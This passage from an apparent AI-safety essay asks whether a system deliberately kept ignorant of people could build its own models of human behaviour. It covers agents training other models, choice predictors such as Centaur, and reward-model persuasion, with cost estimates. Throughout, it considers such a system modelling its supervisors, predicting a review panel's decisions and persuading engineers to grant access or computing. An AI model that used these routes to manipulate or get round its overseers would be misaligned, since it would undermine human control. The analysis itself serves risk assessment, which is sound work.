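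The greatest doubt is where the trained models' knowledge of people came from. The base models had already learned about people from human writing, and ten hours of training mostly brings that knowledge out. Some agents also add their own knowledge. When Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma for the health exam, it invented patients' questions, including "I've been having headaches for the past few days", and wrote suitable answers. A system ignorant of people would presumably write worse questions and answers.

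Other agents got the knowledge from a larger model through distillation, in which the agent collects the larger model's answers to many prompts and trains the small model to imitate them. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined this practice in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another Chinese model, used distillation in 10 of its 28 runs, six of them for the writing or health exam. In the published logs of Claude Fable 5, distillation appears only for these two exams. Gao and colleagues think imitation suits these exams because good answers to them are harder to specify.

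GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never used a larger teacher in the runs that Gao and colleagues observed, and they scored only 9.6 and 12.9 on writing in the official results. The comparison with other agents is suggestive at best, because the agents differ in many other ways and the scores come from separate runs. Still, it fits Gao and colleagues' view that large gains on the writing exam often depend on a teacher. A restricted system could copy this method, but it would need a teacher that already understood people.

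### Systems built to train models

Every agent in the March paper relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, although they were free to use any method. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always after a round of fine-tuning, and they rewarded answers for being correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in a third of its tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent. Most agents improved their results by writing successive versions of the same script with different data or settings.

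TrainExplorer tries to break this habit. A planning agent first consults a library of more than 300 research papers and lists possible training methods. Three other agents then work in a loop. One proposes a change, one writes and runs the code, and one compares the new model's answers with the old model's. They change one component at a time so they can tell what caused an improvement.

This made the system change course more often. TrainExplorer switched to a different training objective or data source from one run to the next 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with 9.5 per cent for GLM-5.2 in an ordinary coding scaffold. TrainExplorer scored 39.0 overall and the ordinary scaffold 31.7. In tests on the smallest base model, removing the planning stage lowered the score by 5.3 points, and allowing several changes at once lowered it by 3.6. These results suggest that a good experimental routine,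 which involves nothing social, can make up for some lack of inventiveness.

In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) also gave an agent human experience, this time as written procedures and ready-made tools for preparing data, training, evaluation, planning and record-keeping. They had noticed that capable agents still made basic mistakes, such as formatting conversations wrongly or losing track of which version of a model to test. With these additions, GPT-5.4's average score rose from 23.2 to 26.9, and that of a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rose from 12.1 to 19.6.

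They also removed the tools one at a time, using Qwen3-4B. With the full set, GPT-5.4 scored 32.6. Much of the work over ten hours is keeping track of files, and without the record-keeping and planning tool it scored 24.1, lower than the 26.7 it scored with no special tools. The share of evaluation commands that failed rose from 7.6 to 19.6 per cent.

Another approach is to train the skill into the agent's own parameters. Gao and colleagues turned datasets from research papers and an evaluation platform into 281 practice tasks, called RSI-Dojo. They had strong models work through the tasks and kept the sessions that followed good practice and produced a better model. They then fine-tuned an open-weight Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on 324 of these sessions.

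Before this training, the Qwen model completed at least one training run in only 15 of the 28 pairings. Afterwards it did so in all 28, and its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1 to 30.0. GPT-5.5 scored 27.8 under the same conditions. The trained model had no web search tool, but it had network access and datasets that Gao and colleagues had downloaded in advance. A fairly small model can therefore learn to train others from a few hundred good examples, and it does not always need to find the data itself.

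Zheng and colleagues applied a similar idea to a stronger model, GLM-5.3, using 350 recorded sessions. Even successful sessions contain bad decisions, so they labelled each decision and trained the model to imitate only the good ones, keeping the rest as context. GLM-5.3's overall score with Qwen3-4B rose from 36.6 to 48.2, compared with 45.6 when it was trained to imitate whole sessions. The training material overlapped with the coding exam, but the improvement was broad. On health conversations, GLM-5.3 went from closing 26 per cent of the gap to closing 94 per cent.

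GLM-5.3 learned to run better experiments in the practice sessions, and the models it trained then became much better at a task involving people. GLM-5.3 already had ordinary knowledge of people, so the experiment doesn't show how much a restricted system would gain from the same practice. But it suggests that a lack of skill at running experiments had been holding GLM-5.3 back on this exam.

Withholding knowledge of people would not remove a system's ability to train other models. Training a model is a technical task that involves coding, statistics and persistent debugging, and developers of a system for science or engineering would probably want it to be good at all of these. They could also withhold knowledge of machine learning, but this would make the system less useful. *AutoTrainess* also suggests that the system could regain some of the ability from instructions and tools it can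 still access.

These agents still need a reliable score to guide their training attempts. Gao and colleagues found that 108 of GPT-5.5's 522 attempts improved on its previous best, compared with 98 of 202 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Even the more efficient agent failed to improve about half the time and relied on the scoring script to find out. A restricted system could use a log of past decisions to score its predictions of people's choices, but to score persuasion it would have to try its arguments on someone.

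### Starting without a base model

PostTrainBench begins after the most expensive stage of training, and there is much less evidence on agents that train a language model from scratch. Rank and colleagues cite the NanoGPT Speedrunning Benchmark of 2025, in which agents tried to reproduce ways people had sped up the training of a small model like GPT-2. With hints, the best agents recovered 46 per cent of the human speed-up. If people had cut a training job from ten hours to eight, an agent at that level would have cut it to a little over nine.

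This result is discouraging for automating research, but less so for self-assembly. The agents fell short at making training faster, and a restricted system might only need training that works, even if it is slow. The 2025 agents were also far weaker than today's, so 46 per cent is probably a low estimate of current ability.

Many predictors do not involve a language model. Rank and colleagues also mention MLE-bench, a set of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. By 2025, agents with elaborate scaffolds had done well enough to earn a medal in up to 47 per cent of them. Building a predictor from a table of past cases is closer to what the coating designer did than anything in PostTrainBench.

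Research inside a leading laboratory is a much larger job than any of these tests, because it involves bigger models, many processors and choosing which questions to pursue. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sped up some tasks but did not yet automate the work of an entry-level researcher. That assessment is now badly out of date. Sonnet 4.5 closed about 5 per cent of the gap on PostTrainBench, and Claude Fable 5.1 closes 83 per cent on Qwen3-4B. A restricted system would not need to run a laboratory anyway. To predict one panel's decisions, it would need suitable data and roughly the skill that agents already show on a single processor in an afternoon.

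## How much data and computing does a model of people take?

A model that predicts people's choices takes very little computing to build if a large record of choices and a starting language model already exist. The best-known example, Centaur, took about five days to train on one processor. Researchers have since matched it with a model less than a hundredth of its size that trained in about four hours. Both models learned from the choices of more than 60,000 people, and replacing that record would cost far more than the computing. Persuasion depends even more on data, because someone has to hold the conversations that supply it.

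### How Centaur works

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight Meta model with 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. Many of the experiments are simple games. In one, a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and sees the points won or lost after each choice. In another, the participant picks the odd one out of three objects. Binz and colleagues rewrote each session as plain text, including the instructions, what the participant saw and every key they pressed.

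They left Llama's parameters unchanged and trained adapters, small sets of extra parameters that adjust what the model does. Most of a language model's parameters are in large tables of numbers, and an adapter adds the product of two thin tables to a large one. For a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, thin tables of 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000 hold 16,000 numbers in total instead of a million. The 8 is the adapter's rank, and a higher rank lets training change the model more. Centaur's adapters add about 105 million parameters, only 0.15 per cent of Llama's total.

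Training adjusts the adapters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts. For *N* choices the loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*c*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ),

where *c*ᵢ is the choice the participant made and *x*ᵢ is everything in the transcript before it. The words of the instructions and the feedback do not count towards the loss, so all of the training goes into predicting what people did.

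If the model gave a probability of 0.8 to one choice that a participant made and 0.5 to the next, the two losses are 0.22 and 0.69, and their average is 0.46. Raising *e* to the power of −0.46 gives 0.63, the geometric mean of the two probabilities. A model that guesses at random between two options has a loss of 0.69. No model can reach zero loss, because people are partly unpredictable.

### New people and new experiments

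Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. Its average loss on these held-out participants was 0.44, meaning it gave what people did a probability of about 64 per cent. Models that psychologists had designed for these experiments had a loss of 0.56, or 57 per cent. Llama without the extra training had a loss of 0.58, or 56 per cent, so a model trained only on text was already almost as good as the psychologists' models. A technically restricted system would presumably start out worse than Llama.

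Predicting how new people will respond in a familiar experiment is easier than predicting responses in an experiment that was missing from the training data. The coating designer faces something like the easier task when the same panel reviews another batch of similar designs. Predicting how the panel would react to a request for more computers is closer to the harder task, because the situation is new.

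Centaur also passed several tests of this kind. Psych-101 contains a game about spaceships, and Centaur predicted people's choices well in a version about magic carpets. It also predicted choices well in a game with three slot machines after training on games with two machines or more than three. Binz and colleagues had deliberately left all studies of logical reasoning out of Psych-101, and on one of these Centaur had a lower loss than Llama (1.65 against 1.92). All of these tests, however, were laboratory tasks with a fixed set of answers.

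### Much smaller models

Oh and Gobet (2026) asked in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* whether Centaur needed 70 billion parameters. They trained fourteen models on Psych-101, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters.

Model size hardly mattered on held-out participants. Fine-tuning reduced the loss of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.731 to 0.528, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.509. With higher-rank adapters, the small model reached 0.513, compared with 0.524 for Oh and Gobet's copy of Centaur. That copy did slightly worse than the published Centaur, so this comparison may favor the small models a little.

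Models that were weaker before fine-tuning gained more from it. This suggests that records of behaviour can make up for some of what a model failed to learn from text, at least within the experiments it trains on. But all fourteen models had already trained on a great deal of human writing, so the comparison does not show how a model trained on none would do.

Size mattered much more on eighteen experiments that were not in Psych-101. Eight of the models that had scored almost the same on familiar experiments ranged from 0.788 to 1.033 on these, and the largest in each family was clearly the best. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had received no behavioural training. A small fine-tuned model can therefore be excellent at the task it trained on but worse than an ordinary language model at a new one.

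### What the computing costs

Oh and Gobet trained each model on a single A100, an Nvidia processor one generation older than the H100. The runs took between 3 and 49 hours. Assuming the processor rents for $3 an hour, the longest run costs $147. The 0.6-billion-parameter model took four hours, or $12. Training all fourteen models once would take 228 hours and cost about $680. If a system failed at ten of the longest runs before succeeding, the failures would cost less than $1,500.

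These prices leave out the cost of training the base models, which other companies had already paid. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) lists the computing used to train several open-weight models. Qwen1.5-0.5B, which is about the size of Oh and Gobet's small model, took 7.2 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations. An H100 running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 5,000 hours, or $15,000 at the same price. Llama-3.1-8B took about a hundred times as many operations, or roughly $1.6 million. A system that had to make its own language model would therefore need much more computing than one that could fine-tune an existing model, but some models of behaviour are short programs that need no language model.

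### What the data costs

For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) paid 601 people £5 each, plus a performance bonus, to play a series of decision games that typically took 36 minutes. They recorded about 273,000 decisions, so the basic pay came to 1.1 pence per decision.

At that rate, the 10.7 million choices in Psych-101 would cost about £120,000. At £5 for each of its 60,092 participants, they would cost about £300,000. Neither figure includes bonuses, recruitment fees or the time of the psychologists who designed the experiments. Both estimates are rough because Psych-101's many studies recruited people in different ways, but the data would cost around a thousand times as much as Oh and Gobet's longest training run.

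A system that only needed to predict people in laboratory games would not have to collect its own data, because Psych-101 is public. Its 254 million tokens probably take up about a gigabyte, which is a small download. But the dataset covers slot machines, lotteries and memory tests, not how a particular safety team reviews a particular kind of report. Only that team can produce those records, and only as fast as it does the reviews.

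A system might need far fewer records than Psych-101 contains. Oh and Gobet also trained models on a sixteenth of the data and then doubled the amount four times. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the four doublings reduced the loss by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008, or 0.046 in total. Fine-tuning on all the data reduced it by 0.138, so the first sixteenth, about 670,000 choices, accounted for two-thirds of the total reduction.

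More people doing the same experiments would add little. Oh and Gobet kept all 160 experiments in every subset, so they did not measure how much adding different kinds of experiment would help. They suspect that variety matters more, since their models were already close to a limit on familiar experiments but far from one on new experiments. If they are right, a restricted system would gain most from seeing people in many different situations, which a log of one kind of decision does not provide.

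### Predicting one particular person

Developers have most reason to worry about the system modelling the few people who supervise it. Psych-101 does not follow participants between experiments, so it cannot show whether a person's behaviour in one experiment helps predict their behaviour in another. Asano and colleagues collected their data to fill this gap. They gave a model one person's choices in one game and had it predict that person's choices in a different game.

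The records helped a little. In games about risk and delay, the model's loss was 0.889 when it was given only a description of the new game. Adding the same person's choices from another game lowered the loss to 0.790, which raises the typical probability given to the person's actual choice from 41 to 45 per cent. Another person's choices lowered it only to 0.858, so most of the gain came from information about the individual. In social games, such as dividing money, the loss fell from 1.125 to 1.065. Cross-game training helped less when the new game was absent from training, and it made predictions slightly worse in three of the twelve games.

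Written descriptions of a person seem less useful than records of what the person did. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled Psych-201, a dataset of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Giving language models a participant's age, gender, nationality, education and questionnaire answers, where available, hardly changed the models' predictions. A restricted system might therefore learn less about its supervisor from a personnel file than from a few hundred of the supervisor's past decisions.

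The same study found that base models predict people better than the assistants that companies make from them. The gap was small in the Qwen2 generation and several times larger in Qwen3.5. Binz and colleagues suggest that post-training rewards correct answers and so removes some of the errors and biases that people show. A system building a model of people would do better to start from a base model, and companies publish many of them. Suitable fine-tuning can also reverse the effect. Centaur predicted people better than its starting model, even on Psych-201 tasks outside its training data.

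### Does the predictor use the task or a shortcut?

People often repeat their last choice, so in some experiments a model could score well by predicting repetition and ignoring what the participant saw. Several critics suspect that Centaur does something similar.

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed the task from the transcripts and found that Centaur still beat the psychologists' models. On other tasks, it did badly once they removed the earlier choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. When they deleted everything except the choices, it still beat the psychologists' models on two. When they instead replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, Centaur did not follow the order and beat the psychologists'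 models on all four. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

The test with the false instruction is weaker than it looks, because the transcripts still showed people pressing other keys, and a model trained to predict those people was right to disregard the instruction. Centaur also predicted better with the full text than with any of the altered versions. Liu and Ding accept this as a sign that it uses some of the context.

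Oh and Gobet ran a broader test on eight of their own models and 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived when they removed part of the transcript:

*R* = (ln *k* − *L*ₐ) / (ln *k* − *L*₀).

Here *k* is the number of possible answers, ln *k* is the loss from guessing, *L*₀ is the loss with the full transcript and *L*ₐ is the loss with the altered one. *R* is 1 if altering the transcript does not increase the loss and 0 if the model then does no better than guessing.

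Without the instructions, *R* was still 0.84. Oh and Gobet then also replaced the details of what people saw and were told with vague phrases such as "some points" or "a shape", and *R* fell to −0.12. With only the earlier choices left, it was −0.26. On average, then, the models could not predict people's choices from the sequence of earlier choices alone. However, a model that merely lacked information could score zero by guessing. These models scored below zero, probably because they had trained only on complete transcripts and the alterations disrupted their predictions. The test may therefore exaggerate how much they depend on the details.

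Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of the trials. This made almost no difference to the predictions in the odd-one-out experiment, where each question is independent of the others. It did change the predictions in an experiment on choosing between money now and money later, where each offer depends on the previous answer. If the model had learned only a general habit of following the sequence, we would expect shuffling to have more similar effects in the two experiments.

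The dispute matters for self-assembly because a system has to use its predictions to choose between actions. Suppose the coating designer's predictor has learned that the panel tends to reject a design after accepting three in a row. This rule may improve its predictions, but the last three decisions are the same whichever design the system submits next, so the rule cannot help it choose. Only the part of a prediction that depends on the design can help with that, so Oh and Gobet's result with the vague phrases is more worrying than Centaur's overall accuracy.

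Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) describes it as heading towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it includes no mechanism for how people think. This is a serious objection to Centaur as psychology, but it offers little reassurance to developers who want a system that can't predict people, since a program can predict whether a panel will approve a design without explaining why.

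Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. They also gave other language models retrieved information about the spaceship game, without training them on it, and some fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. A general language model may therefore need no new behavioural data, at least for one well-known game. But general language models have already been trained on a great deal of text about people, which developers would have withheld from a restricted system.

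### Persuasion needs live conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest experiments on training a model to persuade, recruiting 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model for an average of nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

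They tried two ways of making open-weight Llama models more persuasive. The first was to fine-tune the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This added 0.26 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

The second used a reward model, which Hackenburg and colleagues trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change the participant's mind. At each turn the Llama model wrote at least twelve replies, and the system sent the one the reward model scored highest. This added 2.32 points on average. Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop, went from about 6 points to about 9 and became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

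The reward model is a human model, and it forms a small strategic component when combined with the rule for picking a reply. It works much like the coating designer's formula, with replies in place of coatings. Choosing replies based on predicted reactions helped, but copying successful conversations had no noticeable benefit.

Among models with identical training for conversation, each tenfold increase in computing added 1.83 points. At that rate, matching the reward model's 2.32-point gain from the data would take nearly twenty times as much computing.

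The small model relied on a far larger one to become more persuasive. The reward model was a fine-tuned GPT-4o, which had already learned about people from their writing. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether a small model, or one trained only on technical material, could do the scoring.

At nine minutes each, the 56,283 conversations also took more than 8,400 hours of people's time, which would cost about £69,000 at £8.19 an hour, the average pay in Asano and colleagues' study. A system with an existing archive could train on it without talking to anyone. But an archive of British political arguments may not help much with persuading an engineer to grant access to a server, and gathering new conversations would mean talking to engineers and measuring whether they changed their minds.

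Some persuasion may need much less knowledge of people. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models different instructions, and the most effective was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The instruction to use facts also led to more errors. Under it, the share of a later GPT-4o version's claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

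Neither of the 2026 experiments, with elite debaters and with o3, suggests that the AI systems won through insight into their listeners. A restricted system might therefore need less behavioural data to persuade people than the reward model did. But none of the experiments separates the effect of the facts from the effect of knowing how to present them.

The reward model's gain in persuasion does not seem to come only from adding facts. Using the model added 1.15 checkable claims per conversation, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of persuasion when the researchers compared instructions. The extra claims would therefore explain roughly 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain. This calculation is crude, but it suggests that the reward model had also learned something about which replies persuade people.

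### Reactions to long plans

To foresee how people will respond to a plan, a system has to predict one reaction, assume it happens and then predict the next. Centaur's main tests are easier because the transcript before each prediction contains the participant's actual behavior up to that point, so an early mistake doesn't affect later predictions.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, use a game to explain the difference between predicting a person's next choice and simulating their behavior. The player chooses between two slot machines, one of which pays out more often for the first 50 rounds and the other for the next 50. Suppose a participant changes machines once in the 100 rounds. A rule that predicts they will repeat their previous choice is wrong only once after the first round, but if the rule plays the game by itself, it never changes machines.

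Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play by itself, adding its own choices to the transcript. When the better machine changed, Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. Llama had been worse at predicting the next choice, but it behaved more like the players in the comparison data. Those players were simulated with a standard learning model, so this result alone is not decisive. The researchers also used a second game with human data. People explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not show this pattern.

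Binz and colleagues had reported success with that second game: in their simulations, Centaur earned about as many points as people (54.1 against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices changed from round to round. A model can match people's average score and still get the order of events wrong, and a planner most needs to know the order.

These games last a few minutes and involve one person. In a larger study of human planning, which Oh and Gobet mention, researchers trained networks on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of four-in-a-row. That is nearly eight times as many choices as Psych-101 contains, all from one board game with fixed rules. The networks predicted moves that a purpose-built psychological model missed, so people's planning is partly predictable given enough examples.

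There are far fewer examples of how institutions respond to long plans. If a system could follow ten plans at once and each took six months, collecting 3,000 outcomes, the number of decisions in the coating company's log, would take 150 years. Faster processors would not shorten the wait. Historical records would provide some cases immediately, but the people, rules and circumstances differ between them. Almost every situation would be new to a predictor trained on these records, and new situations are where Oh and Gobet's small models did worst.

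## Could it do without a language model, or without data on people?

Centaur and smaller models like it combine a language model trained on human writing with a large record of people's choices. Developers could try to withhold either from a restricted system. With the record but no language model, the system could still predict people's choices in a narrow task about as well as it could with both. Without the record, it would have to reason from the rules of the situation, which is enough to beat people at some games but often fails when the system needs their cooperation.

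### Searching for a program

A human model can be a short program with a few adjustable numbers. Suppose someone chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. The program keeps an estimated value *v* for each machine and, after a payout *r*, updates the value of the machine that paid it:

*v* ← *v* + *α*(*r* − *v*).

If *α* = 0.2 and a machine valued at 10 points pays out 20, its value rises to 12. The program predicts that the person will probably pick the machine with the higher value. People differ in *α*, so an optimiser looks for the *α* that makes a person's recorded choices most probable. Psychologists have written programs like this by hand for decades.

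Program search automates the writing of the model. A language model proposes a program, and ordinary software fits the program's adjustable numbers and scores its predictions on choices left out of the fitting. The best programs go into the next prompt as examples, and the cycle repeats. The method comes from mathematics, where *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* applied it to problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Predicting human behaviour is a problem of this kind whenever there is a log of past choices to check against.

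Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models*, ran this cycle with open-weight models of about 70 billion parameters. Their system, GeCCo, gives the model a description of an experiment, some participants' choices and a code template. The model writes three programs in each of ten rounds. Rmus and colleagues scored the programs by the Bayesian information criterion,

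BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*,

where *k* is the number of adjustable numbers, *n* is the number of choices and *L* is the probability the program gives to all of those choices together. Lower scores are better. With 100 choices, each extra number adds 4.6 to the score, so it is worth having only if it makes the recorded choices at least ten times as probable.

In one experiment, people compared two options on four features that differed in reliability. GeCCo's best program scored 39.4, against 52.0 for the best model from the psychology literature. The program weighted each feature by its reliability, then applied a discount that increased from one feature to the next. It uses all four features when there is no discount and only the first when the discount is very heavy, so the size of the discount covers several strategies with a single number. The older model needed four numbers. A search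 took at most eight hours on four A100 processors, which would cost about $100 if each rents for $3 an hour.

A search that rewards accuracy can also produce programs that look up the answer in the data instead of predicting it. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) guard against this by corrupting the later part of a record and rejecting any program whose earlier predictions change. A restricted system that was good at testing software could run this check without knowing any psychology.

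### People playing rock-paper-scissors

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) applied program search to rock-paper-scissors, a game in which players try to predict each other. Their data were 129,087 choices made by 411 people playing against simple computer opponents. Each game lasted 300 rounds, and players gained 3 points for a win, lost 1 for a defeat and got none for a tie. Some opponents followed a fixed rule, such as usually playing whatever would have beaten the person's last move. Others looked for patterns in the person's moves and tried to exploit them.

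The search used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind tool in which a language model repeatedly edits programs. It started from a program that gave rock, paper and scissors a probability of one third each. This is the game's Nash equilibrium: if both players choose this way, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. AlphaEvolve then looked for programs that were accurate and simple, with at most ten adjustable numbers.

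Wang and colleagues compared the results with three other predictors. The first was the equilibrium. The second was a standard model from behavioural game theory, which studies how people actually play games, extended to learn what tends to follow each recent sequence of moves. The third was a small recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary from one round to the next.

On human games left out of the search, AlphaEvolve's best program clearly beat the behavioural model and did about as well as the neural network, while the equilibrium did worst. A simpler program, about fifty lines long, was almost as accurate. It learns which moves have worked well after each combination of previous moves, counts how often the opponent has played each move, and adds a tendency to repeat the last move. A system playing against a person could run this program to predict the person's most likely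 move, then choose the move that beats it. The program and that rule would together make a small strategic component.

The program describes an average player of one game. Most participants played only once, so Wang and colleagues fitted its adjustable numbers to everyone together. To exploit a particular opponent's habits, the system would need enough of that person's games to refit the numbers.

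### What the code-writing model already knew

These searches had help that a restricted system might lack. Wang and colleagues told the language model in its prompt that it was a renowned expert in behavioural game theory with deep knowledge of psychology. They also expected it to draw on existing theories of how people play. The simple program's tendency to repeat moves, for example, is a bias psychologists already knew about.

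An experiment with rats comes closest to measuring how much this help matters. In *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior*, Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write programs that modelled how rats chose between two options whose rewards drifted over time. Prompts that described the data and suggested a type of learning model led to better programs than uninformative prompts did. But even with uninformative prompts, the language model still had whatever it had learned about animal learning in training.

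Kwon and colleagues varied the starting program instead. They ran the search five times from a null program and five times from a model that psychologists had designed for the task. The table gives the average BIC on new participants, where lower is better.

| Task | Psychologists' model | Search from null program | Search from psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 255.2 | 240.5 | 221.3 |
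| Learning | 76.1 | 70.6 | 74.5 |
| Memory | 61.8 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

Starting from the psychologists' model improved the results considerably for planning but made them slightly worse for learning and memory. The search beat the psychologists' models on all three tasks even when it did not start from them. The language model, Qwen2.5-32B, had still learned from general text, so these results show only that the search did not need to be given the theory.

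Rmus and colleagues also varied parts of their system and found that feedback from earlier rounds and the language model's reasoning ability mattered most. A restricted system could have both, since the feedback comes from the log and reasoning is useful in any technical work.

Some of the discovered programs also contradict the theories that a language model would have learned. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) searched for programs that predict which of four options people will choose. In the standard theory, people adjust an option's value gradually, so several good payouts should all encourage them to stay with it. In the discovered programs, the latest payout replaces the option's old value, while earlier payouts raise the values of the other options. Only the latest payout should therefore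 encourage people to stay, while earlier ones should encourage them to switch. Kasenberg and colleagues checked the data and found this pattern, so the search had found something in the records that was missing from the standard theory.

A language model can also greatly reduce the searching. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied people's mistakes on puzzles that involve working out a rule from a few coloured grids. The researchers gave a language model a program for the correct rule and a person's wrong answer, and had it edit the program until the program produced that answer. This worked for 52.5 per cent of the wrong attempts on one set of puzzles. Trying every possible change to a single line, more than 16 million changes, worked for only 25.8 per cent. The comparison favours the language model, which could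 change several lines at once and was shown the mistake it had to explain. Its advantage could come from knowledge of which edits make sense in code, which a restricted system would also have.

The code-writing models in all of these experiments had learned from ordinary human writing. A model trained only on code would probably need more attempts and might miss ideas that a psychologist would try early. But the scoring would still steer it towards accurate programs, and extra attempts at this scale take little compute.

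### Predictors that need no language model

Small neural networks are clearer evidence because they start with no knowledge of psychology. The network that matched AlphaEvolve's program on human rock-paper-scissors had layers of 8 or 16 units. A recurrent layer that size has roughly a thousand adjustable numbers, compared with Centaur's 70 billion. Castro Rivadeneira and colleagues found that a simple network predicted their rats' behavior significantly better than either the psychologists' models or the discovered programs. In Kasenberg and colleagues' four-option task, the discovered programs beat the psychologists' model by 5.8 percentage points, and a network beat the programs by another 0.9 points.

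Researchers use language models in this work largely because they want programs they can read. For example, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) present the programs in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* as hypotheses about how people and animals think. A system that only needed to predict people could use a network that nobody understands.

Other methods extract a readable formula without using a language model for ideas. *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* introduces SPICE, which trains recurrent networks on people's choices and then looks for short equations that describe what the networks learned. The general technique is to list many possible terms, such as *v*, *r*, *v*² and *vr*, and find the few that account for how a value changes. If the resulting weights are 0.2 for *r*, −0.2 for *v* and zero for everything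 else, the method has rediscovered the slot-machine rule with *α* = 0.2. *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans* (LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues, 2025) applies equation discovery to human learning and concludes that the learning is nonlinear, unlike that simple rule.

*Toward an automated science of the mind* (Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues, 2026) compares searches that use a language model with equation discovery. The searches are very general but inherit the biases of the language model's training data. Equation discovery relies more on the records but can express fewer kinds of model. That narrower range may not matter much for a restricted system with a good log, because a review panel's decisions probably don't need an elaborate formula.

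Prior knowledge helps more when records are scarce. On Kasenberg and colleagues' monkey data, the network did worse than the model researchers had written by hand, probably because the dataset was smaller. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* describes a compromise in which psychological theory sets a model's overall structure and networks learn the details. A system without the theory would need more data to compensate, and a small team of supervisors may not produce enough.

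These small predictors also cannot use information that has no place in their input. The rock-paper-scissors network receives only moves and points, so it cannot predict whether an engineer will grant access to a server. Centaur could handle a new story about magic carpets because it takes ordinary text. Without a language model, a restricted system could build many separate choice predictors, but it would have trouble with situations unlike any in its logs.

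### Learning by playing against copies of itself

A system with no records of people could still practise against itself. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero was given only the rules of chess and learned through self-play, by playing against copies of itself. It then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs at the time. AlphaZero needed no human games because the quality of a chess move doesn't depend on who the opponent is.

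Game theory explains why this works in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium strategy there guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent, and the opponent's mistakes can only improve it. But the player gives up the extra gain that a model of the opponent would bring. With Wang and colleagues' scoring, choosing at random earns an average of 0.67 points a round against anyone. Against a person who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, always playing paper would earn 1.25.

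Self-play only approximates an equilibrium in a complicated game, so a program trained this way can become extremely strong against players like itself without learning to handle every strategy. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and others trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned mainly by self-play. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo with a strategy that human amateurs could learn to copy.

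A system trained by self-play can also predict people to some extent when they are trying to win the same game. In 2020, Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced Maia, a set of chess networks trained to predict the moves of human players at different levels. Maia predicted up to about 52 per cent of moves correctly. Leela, an engine that learned by self-play like AlphaZero, matched people's moves up to about 46 per cent of the time. A position often has around 30 legal moves, so Leela's result is far better than chance. People and engines often choose the same move because some moves are plainly good. Training on human games helps most with predicting mistakes, which a strong engine is trained to avoid.

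### When the other player has to cooperate

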